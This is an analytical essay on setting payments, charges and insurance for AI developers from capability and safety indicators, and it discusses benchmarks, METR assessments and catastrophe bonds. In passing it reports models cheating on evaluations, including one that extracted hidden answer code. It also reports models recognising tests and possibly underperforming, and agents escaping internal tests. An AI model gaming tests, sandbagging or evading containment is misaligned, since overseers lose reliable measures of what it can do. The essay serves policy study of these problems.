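Even within software, benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reports that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The payer could correct for a constant exaggeration by lowering the rate, but Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, the charge would rise faster than real ability. But his figures come from research work, where success is often hard to judge.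 An attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked, so the benchmark may be more accurate for hacking.

Because scores are better at ranking models than at measuring how far apart they are, a payer might prefer a charge that rises in steps. But at each step, a small difference in score changes the charge by a large amount, and the score may depend on a judgment about how to count.

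### When the scoring rule decides the bill

In June 2026 METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

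| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range | Does a charge that starts at 40 hours fall due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

OpenAI would owe nothing under METR's standard rule and would owe the charge under either of the other two. If the charge were $1 million an hour, counted from zero, the bill would be $11.3 million under the standard rule and $71 million or more than $270 million under the others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the standard rule puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

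A payer could defend any of these rules. Counting a cheating run as a failure is reasonable for measuring how much useful work a model can do, because the model has not done the task. But if the payment is a charge on danger, a model that cheats more often would get a lower score and a smaller bill under that rule, even though finding a way around a test's restrictions is itself an ability that should worry a payer. Counting the run as a success credits the model with days of work that it skipped. Excluding such runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

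The assessors could close the loopholes and run those tasks again, which takes time but gives a better answer than any scoring rule. Either way, a payer should choose the scoring rule before it sees the results.

The choice would affect developers unequally. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. If the tests used to set a charge found similar rates, changing the rule would hardly affect OpenAI's bill but could greatly change Google's.

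METR considered none of its three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. This expert judgment is sensible, but a developer with $50 million at stake would dispute it.

### Ceilings and faulty questions

An assessment cannot measure capabilities beyond its hardest tasks. METR (2026) expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 in January and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded collection as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A charge based on these figures would have stopped rising just as models were becoming most dangerous.

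The figures are also uncertain below the ceiling. METR (2026) reports that the choice of tasks alone often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and that other reasonable curves would shorten the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. With a different curve, a model measured at 20 hours could be measured at 13, which would put it below a 16-hour threshold.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. A payer could therefore charge each developer based on how it compares with the others, as American Nuclear Insurers does with operating history. Such a charge would again not reflect a rise in danger across the whole industry.

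In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful.

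Longer tasks can measure higher levels of capability, but they cost more. If METR paid three professionals $100 an hour to complete a 200-hour task so that it could time them, it would spend $60,000, and thirty such tasks would cost $1.8 million. Open-ended tasks also need people to judge the answers, and a developer can dispute those judgments more easily than automated scores.

Some benchmark questions are flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so even a perfect programmer could score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores.

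FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors too. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, issued a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Three months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, so that tier can no longer separate the strongest models. Correcting a benchmark changes every score on it, so comparing results across years requires retesting the old models.

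### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

The large developers already use capability as an exposure measure. In their safety policies, they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model crosses one, but they usually decide for themselves whether a model has done so.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In November OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High thresholds for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. Its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach the High threshold for self-improvement. Mowshowitz, who quotes the conclusions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks the models probably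 don't belong in the Critical category for biology, but he is not confident of this.

Developers do sometimes treat their own models as having reached a capability threshold, as OpenAI did on cybersecurity. But if that decision also triggered a charge, a developer would have another reason to find that its model fell just short of the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research would be hard to check. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company reported that its models had not reached it. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that, as of October, progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold lies well inside that range. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in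 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had probably crossed it. Anthropic may still have been right in August, since METR's estimate is for two months later and for kinds of work that are easy to measure.

Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusions about Sol that relied on confidential information, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

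Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this access, which each company grants at its discretion, with the independence of bank examiners. A payer could require access in its contract. Its own staff would then see the evidence in confidence, and a developer that withheld it would pay the charge for the higher band.

### Safety benchmarks that track ability

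A payer might try to avoid rewarding capability by paying for scores on safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. It combined each model's results on standard ability tests into one capability score, then compared these scores with safety benchmark results across many models. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability closely. For example, a model that knows more will make fewer false statements on a benchmark of truthful answers. A payer that used a benchmark that tracks capability would mostly reward larger models.

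Later evidence suggests that some kinds of safety are more separate from capability. AISI found that resistance to attack depends little on scientific ability, and Gray Swan's figures on cheating vary widely among current models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places in the cheating test, and these two companies also build some of the most capable models. Capability may explain part of their lead, or they may spend more on preventing cheating.

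The payer could subtract the part of a safety score that capability explains. If similarly capable models usually score 80 on a safety benchmark and a developer's model scores 86, the payer would reward the six extra points. This makes the measurement noisier. If safety scores have a correlation of 0.9 with capability, capability accounts for 81% of their variation, and the spread of the remainder is about 44% of the original. Random error stays as large as before, so it becomes about 2.3 times as large relative to what the payer is trying to measure.

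### Lowering the score without lowering the danger

A developer that pays more when its model is more capable has a reason to test it badly. It could use a poor scaffold, allow too little time, or stop looking for better instructions while the score is still below a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues note that a leading model's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the systems around it, so no single set-up is the true one. The payer could give its own testers a bonus for every improvement on the developer's result. If the developer reports eight hours and the testers reach 14, the payer should charge for 14 and give less weight to the developer's figures in future.

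The choice of which version to test also creates a loophole, because the strongest model is often one that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. When METR included them, it estimated that the company's progress on benchmark scores had accelerated to 1.9 times the earlier rate, up from about 1.7 in a previous estimate without the latest internal models. Agents can also escape during internal tests, as OpenAI's did in July, so a charge should cover every model that a developer runs, from the day it starts using the model internally.

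Test dates matter because capability rises quickly. If the horizon of a developer's models doubles every four months, a test two months before release would show a horizon of 12 hours when the released model's is 17. If the payer updated the charge only once a year, it would be out by a factor of eight by the end of the year. New scaffolds can also improve a model after its release, so the payer should repeat the test on models already in use.

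Training on test items raises scores, which helps a developer if the payer rewards high scores or if customers compare them. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's data in 2025 contained only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, and that their topics were public. Two more successes on those tasks would raise a model's success rate from 50% to 64%. A developer could cause this by accident if it trained its model on similar subjects. If high scores instead incur a charge, a developer would want its model to do badly on the listed tasks and well everywhere else. In both cases the payer should keep its tasks private, as with red-team attacks. About 15% of METR's enlarged collection was public.

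Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that one model showed signs of such recognition 2% of the time early in training and 20.6% later. In November 2026, OpenAI reported more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A successful run still proves that a model has an ability, but a failed run is becoming weaker evidence that the model lacks it. A payer can limit the effect of misleading failures with a minimum charge based on the computing power used in training, which a model's behaviour in a test cannot change.

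## Combining indicators into a payment rule

A payer that trusts none of its indicators with much money can divide the payment among several. This helps if the developer has to game each one separately. In the earlier model, the payer paid b for each point on an indicator equal to a + k·g, where a is safety effort and g is gaming. Now let the payer use n indicators and pay b/n per point on each. A unit of safety effort raises all of them by a point and still earns b. A unit of gaming raises only one and earns k·b/n, so the developer stops at k·b/n units of gaming on each indicator. Together the n tricks cost

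n × (k·b/n)²/2 = k²·b²/(2n),

which is 1/n of what a single trick cost at the same rate. The best rate therefore rises from V/(1 + k²) to

b = V/(1 + k²/n).

At k = 3, the best rate is 0.10V with one indicator, 0.18V with two and 0.31V with four. The net benefit rises with the rate, from 10% to 31% of the ideal.

The formula assumes that the developer needs a different trick for each indicator. If one trick moves them all, a unit of it earns the developer the full k·b, and the payer gains nothing by splitting the payment. A model that recognises tests could move them all, because it could behave well for a red team, stay inside its enclosure during a containment test and underperform in a capability assessment.

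The formula also assumes that real safety work moves every indicator, which is only partly true. Protecting a model's weights against theft doesn't make the model more resistant to jailbreaks. If each kind of safety work improves only one indicator, as each gaming trick does, the developer again does k units of gaming for each unit of safety effort, and the best rate on each indicator falls back to V/(1 + k²). The payer then covers more routes to catastrophe but gets no extra protection against gaming.

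Adding a poor indicator can lower the rate a payment rule supports if that indicator gets too much weight. Suppose one indicator has k = 1 and another has k = 3. The better one alone supports a rate of 0.50V, while an equal split supports only 0.29V. The best weights are proportional to 1/k², which puts 90% of the money on the better indicator and 10% on the other. This split supports 0.53V, slightly more than the better indicator alone.

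### Thresholds and sliding scales

A payer can offer a lump sum for reaching a threshold or a smaller amount for each point. Suppose it offers $50 million for a score of 70. A developer at 69 would spend almost $50 million to gain one more point by any means, and a developer at 40 may not try. If the payer instead offers $1 million a point, both developers have the same modest incentive to improve.

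Measurement error also matters more near a threshold. If the score has a standard error of five points, a developer that deserves a score of 65 has a 16% chance of collecting the $50 million, and one that deserves 75 has a 16% chance of missing it. On the sliding scale, a five-point error changes the payment by $5 million.

Thresholds work better than a sliding scale for controls that a developer either has or lacks. Cyber insurers make cover conditional on such controls. Trout suggests that AI insurers could likewise refuse to cover developers that lack certain protections against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A payer could set a few such conditions and use a sliding scale for developers that meet them.

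### Adding and multiplying

Averaging the indicators lets a developer make up for a bad score with good ones. Whether a payment rule should allow this depends on how the dangers are connected. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and a monitor catches half of the rest, so 0.5% get through. The strong filter makes up for the weak monitor because an attacker must get past both.

Theft, jailbreaks and escaping agents are separate routes to a catastrophe. If their yearly risks are 2%, 0.1% and 0.1%, the total is about 2.2%, and removing both smaller risks still leaves 2%. For separate routes, a payer can multiply the scores instead of adding them. With three scores, it would then take the cube root of the product to keep the result on the same scale as an average.

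In a hypothetical example, outside testers score three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, from 0 to 10 on each of incident handling, red-team findings and security tests. The capability assessment measures exposure, so it scales the charge rather than counting as a safety score. Each developer's charge is $10 million × exposure × (10 − combined score).

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
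| Incidents | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Red-team findings | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Security tests | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Exposure, from the capability assessment | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Combined score, adding | 6.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Combined score, multiplying | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Charge, adding | $67 million | $80 million | $47 million |
| Charge, multiplying | $91 million | $80 million | $48 million |

Alder scores better than Birch under the additive rule but worse under the multiplicative one, where its other scores make up less for its poor security. Cedar has the worst safety score under both rules but pays least, because its model is half as dangerous. If the payer had instead treated low capability as a fourth safety score, giving Cedar 10 and the others 5, Cedar would have had the highest average of the three.

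The rules also give Alder different incentives. If the rule adds the scores, Alder saves $6.7 million for one more point on any of them. If it multiplies them, Alder saves about $16 million for one more point on security and about $4 million for one more point on red-teaming.

This concentration has drawbacks. If the security testers by chance score Alder 1 instead of 2, its charge rises by $22 million, compared with $6.7 million under the additive rule. A score of zero would cancel the credit Alder earned on its other indicators. Alder would also focus its gaming on the security test, where each point is worth most. In the model, Alder's three indicators then protect the payer about as well as two with equal weights. A multiplicative rule therefore needs its most reliable measurement on the indicator where a developer is weakest, and the payer will not know beforehand which one that is.

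### Rankings and fixed standards

A payer can compare developers with one another, as American Nuclear Insurers does through its Engineering Rating Factor, or with a fixed standard. Changes in the tests affect a ranking less. If a new attack tool makes every safeguard look weaker, every developer's score against a fixed standard falls, but the order of the developers may hardly change. Rankings also keep the payer's budget predictable.

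Rankings discourage developers from helping one another, though. Suppose one developer finds a technique that would add ten points to any developer's score. If the payer offers $1 million a point against a fixed standard, the developer earns $10 million whether or not it shares the technique. Under a ranking, it loses its lead if it shares. The milestones that Rehse and colleagues proposed, which pay only the first developer to reach each one, also discourage sharing until someone reaches them. Safety research already benefits competitors who did not pay for it, so a payer should be reluctant to give developers another reason to keep it to themselves.

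A handful of developers could also agree to do less safety work. If they all cut back equally, their ranking and payments would stay the same. The payer could limit this by setting a fixed minimum score and ranking only the developers that reach it.

### Catastrophe bonds and a risk index

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a payment rule in which AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets as collateral. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the collateral goes towards the damage and the investors lose it.

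The coupon is the yearly loss that investors expect, plus the same loss times a risk multiple that rewards them for bearing it. Multiples on past catastrophe bonds ran from about 2 to 5. For AI, AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% of the collateral and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the collateral a year. It supposes that five developers could each pay about $10 million. At these rates, $50 million a year supports about $350 million to $500 million of collateral, or $70 million to $100 million for each developer.

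Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. AI Frontiers does not set the size of the surcharge. If the worst rating brought a multiple of 6 and the best a multiple of 4, moving from worst to best would lower the coupon by four percentage points and save $2.8 million to $4 million a year. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at a rate of $4 million in less than two hours. Even eliminating the coupon would save only $10 million a year.

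For the surcharge to reach 1% of that revenue, or $200 million, each developer would need $5 billion of collateral. According to AI Frontiers, the whole market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion in the coming years. At the proposed size, the index would affect developers mainly through publicity and the disclosures investors would demand. The bond would also slightly weaken the incentive to be careful, because investors would bear up to $100 million of damage that the developer might otherwise pay for.

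The bond also needs a trigger, the event that releases the money. A court award identifies the responsible company but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources above some limit, allows fast payment, but nobody knows which events reliably indicate a catastrophe. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids disputes over blame but makes other developers share the cost of one developer's failure. AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, so that a technical event would move the money into escrow and a court would later release it.

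Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. An AI catastrophe would probably bring down technology shares just as the bonds lost money, so investors in AI catastrophe bonds would want a higher return or would have to hedge by betting against those shares. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators assumed. It could equally mean that investors didn't understand the product.

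Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, make a related objection. They doubt that the bond market would discover the price of AI risk, because developers know far more than investors and someone must still pay to assess the risk before a bond is issued. Catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) is more hopeful that large AI incidents would create a bond market for AI risk, and expects insurance to weaken developers' incentive to understate their risks.

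Investors have an advantage over a government that pays out of taxes, since they lose money if an AI developer fools the index. But they may not run the index. AI Frontiers compares it to a credit rating. Before 2008, the agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities were paid by the issuers, and investors lost money. An AI index could repeat this mistake if the rated companies choose and pay the rater.

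### A mandatory mutual insurer

The compulsory catastrophe insurance that Trout recommends would put much more money at stake. Each developer would need cover of about $2 billion or more against named catastrophes. Policies would have to cover attacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons, which insurers usually exclude. He would also forbid developers to use a pure captive, an insurer that a firm owns and that covers only that firm, because such an insurer would hardly restrain its owner.

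He doubts that ordinary insurers would sell this cover. From conversations with them, he reports that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurers to pool the risk in a joint underwriting association, with higher premiums.

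If a mutual charged 8% on $2 billion of cover, the standard premium would be $160 million a year. The safest developer would pay $128 million and the riskiest $208 million if the mutual used the same range as American Nuclear Insurers, from 0.8 to 1.3 times the standard premium. The $80 million difference is at least twenty times the saving under the bond proposal, but only 0.4% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

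Trout expects a mutual insurer to reduce accidents more through its engineers than its prices. Insurers tell him that policies above about $100 million get far more of their attention, and most of the insurers that have reduced accidents in other industries were mutuals. Members have a reason to watch one another, and developers could lend the mutual their own specialists, as nuclear operators have done. Trout and colleagues would combine the mutual with catastrophe bonds and a government guarantee for losses beyond its means. They would also use scores from technical tests in setting premiums, because there are no loss records.

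A mutual insurer owned by five AI developers might be less strict than a larger one. Trout argues that no single member would control the board. But if the board can set premiums that differ by $80 million, three members could raise a rival's costs, or all five could settle for lenient inspections. American law would not let the mutual exclude a developer arbitrarily, so it could not simply expel a reckless member. If a government required developers to buy this insurance, it would probably have to appoint some of the people who choose the indicators and their weights.

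### Asking experts for the price

A payer could also ask people to weigh the evidence instead of using a formula. Trout mentions that prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events, might help a government set premiums, but says they need much more work to be viable. One difficulty with a market on catastrophe is that traders who bet on it collect only if it happens, perhaps after decades, and may be unable to collect at all if it is severe enough.

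*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) works out a scheme in which developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, and the government would promise to cover damage that nobody could insure. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a yearly survey. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from a run at 0.01%, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million.

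The survey would pay respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which needs no disaster to check the answers. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Part of the score is

ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share).

Suppose 40% of experts say the yearly risk is above 0.1%, but experts predicted, on average, that 25% would. Those who gave this answer score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The 60% who said the risk was below 0.1% score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so each respondent should expect their honest answer to be the one that is more common than predicted, provided that most others are honest too.

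Developers would still gain by understating the risk, so Trout would leave out a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee, ensure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers, and fine collusion. He prefers this fee to Weil's punitive damages because developers would know the charge beforehand, whereas a court's award would be so unpredictable that developers might invest in lawyers.

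The method, however, only rewards experts for reporting their views honestly, so if they all share a mistaken view, the fee will be wrong. Trout's sample question also covers only how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Two developers that used the same amount would pay the same fee, no matter how careful they were. To account for that difference, the experts would have to rate each developer by name, and they would need the results of red-teaming and security tests to do so.

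Trout would spend the fees on safety research that developers choose. Under his matching formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. One developer giving $5 million gets no match, while five giving $1 million each get a $20 million match, for a total of $25 million. The formula therefore gives more to research that several competitors want.

### Secret weights and random tests

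A payer could publish its indicators but keep their weights secret. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) identifies conditions in which such an opaque scheme beats any transparent one, and even cancels the advantage that the agent gains from knowing which task is easier for it. The scheme relies on the agent's dislike of risk, though, and a wealthy developer that cares little about risk has less reason to hedge by spreading its effort across the indicators. A multiplicative rule also rewards balanced effort, and the payer can publish it in full.

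Secret weights would be especially awkward for a tax authority. A company must be able to work out its tax bill, budget for it and appeal against it. An official who sets the weights after seeing the scores could also favour one company. An insurer has more freedom, since a customer who dislikes its judgment may be able to go elsewhere, but the customer cannot do so if insurance is mandatory and there is only one insurer.

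Tax authorities publish their rules but choose whom to audit without warning. A payer for AI safety could similarly publish the indicators, weights and formula but keep the test questions, dates and topics secret. It could also announce that it will pick one indicator at random each year and base the whole payment on it.

The draw gives a developer that does not mind risk the same incentives as an equal split. A point on any of three indicators has a one-in-three chance of earning the full rate, so in the model the best rate is the same. Suppose the payer offers $5 million a point and Alder scores 9, 9 and 2. An equal split earns it about $33 million. A random draw earns it $45 million two times in three and $10 million one time in three, which averages the same. The payer has to run only one set of tests, so it can afford to run them well. The draw must take place when it is too late for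 the developer to prepare for the chosen tests, and someone other than the payer should witness it.

### Who could verify the scores

Someone independent has to produce the numbers used in any payment formula. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly outside audits of AI developers' safety practices. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the audits apply, starting in 2028, to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

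The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, so a developer that promises little will find it easier to pass. Such an audit could be a condition for payment, but it does not measure how safe a developer is. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that the state will get the full audit reports and the public will get only redacted summaries. An insurer or a foundation would need a contract with the developer to see the full reports.

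In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, a representative of TechNet, a technology lobby group, objected that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits. The fine for a violation is at most $3 million, about as much as a developer would save each year by moving from the worst to the best score on the bond proposal's index.

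Two Californian bills from 2025 addressed who may act as a verifier. SB 813, as introduced, proposed letting the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and giving certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm. This protection would be a payment in kind, with the certificate as its payment basis. It could be worth far more than a tax credit to a company facing large claims. However, it would reduce what the company stands to lose from an accident, and certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct.

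The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 includes an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee for each company. President Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a payer could not rely on access that a company may withdraw.

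Trout and colleagues call for accrediting auditors and for a common rating schedule for AI agents, modelled on the one American insurers use to grade towns' fire protection. They also suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests of a model's ability to help with biological weapons or hacking, since no private tester could produce those scores. Good verification is expensive compared with the smaller payment schemes. One realistic test of security against a criminal syndicate would cost about $1 million, a quarter to a third of the $3 million to $4 million that the bond's index puts at stake for each developer.

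### Mandates and liability instead

If the indicators are easy to game, a government might do better to require specific safeguards or to make developers pay for the harm they cause. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence from cyber insurance supports this view. A government also may not want to give public funds to rich companies for precautions they should take anyway. The minimum safety rules in Tsoy's model work without payments, although strict ones cut profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

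A mandate avoids the measurement problem only when the safeguard is easy to observe, such as a login system. A rule requiring developers to keep their agents contained needs a containment test, and a developer would game that test harder if failing blocked a product than if failing cost $5 million. Liability is based on real harm, but Weil's proposal for extending it to catastrophes depends on courts estimating the same risks.

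A stronger alternative is to charge only for exposure and leave precautions to regulators. Trout points out that the American government once did this with nuclear power, setting indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, which gave operators no reason to be careful beyond choosing a smaller plant. The US oil spill fund similarly relies on a fixed tax per barrel. Trout thinks a fund like this is reasonable only alongside strict regulation. For AI, this would mean a charge on computing power or capability, with inspectors who can stop a dangerous release. This approach needs fewer indicators, but the inspectors would have to know which precautions work, and most of the people who might know now work for the developers.

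Payments and rules can also support each other. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) expects regulators to do better once insurers have worked out which risks matter and which designs are safe. Car insurers, for example, helped develop the airbag and then lobbied the government to require it. Trout does not claim that insurance could fully replace regulation.

The government would pay only for the testing if surcharges on worse developers funded the discounts for better ones. Trout would also give his indemnity programme an expiry date. A payer using indicators could do the same, renewing the payments after five years only if developers with better security scores had suffered fewer real intrusions.
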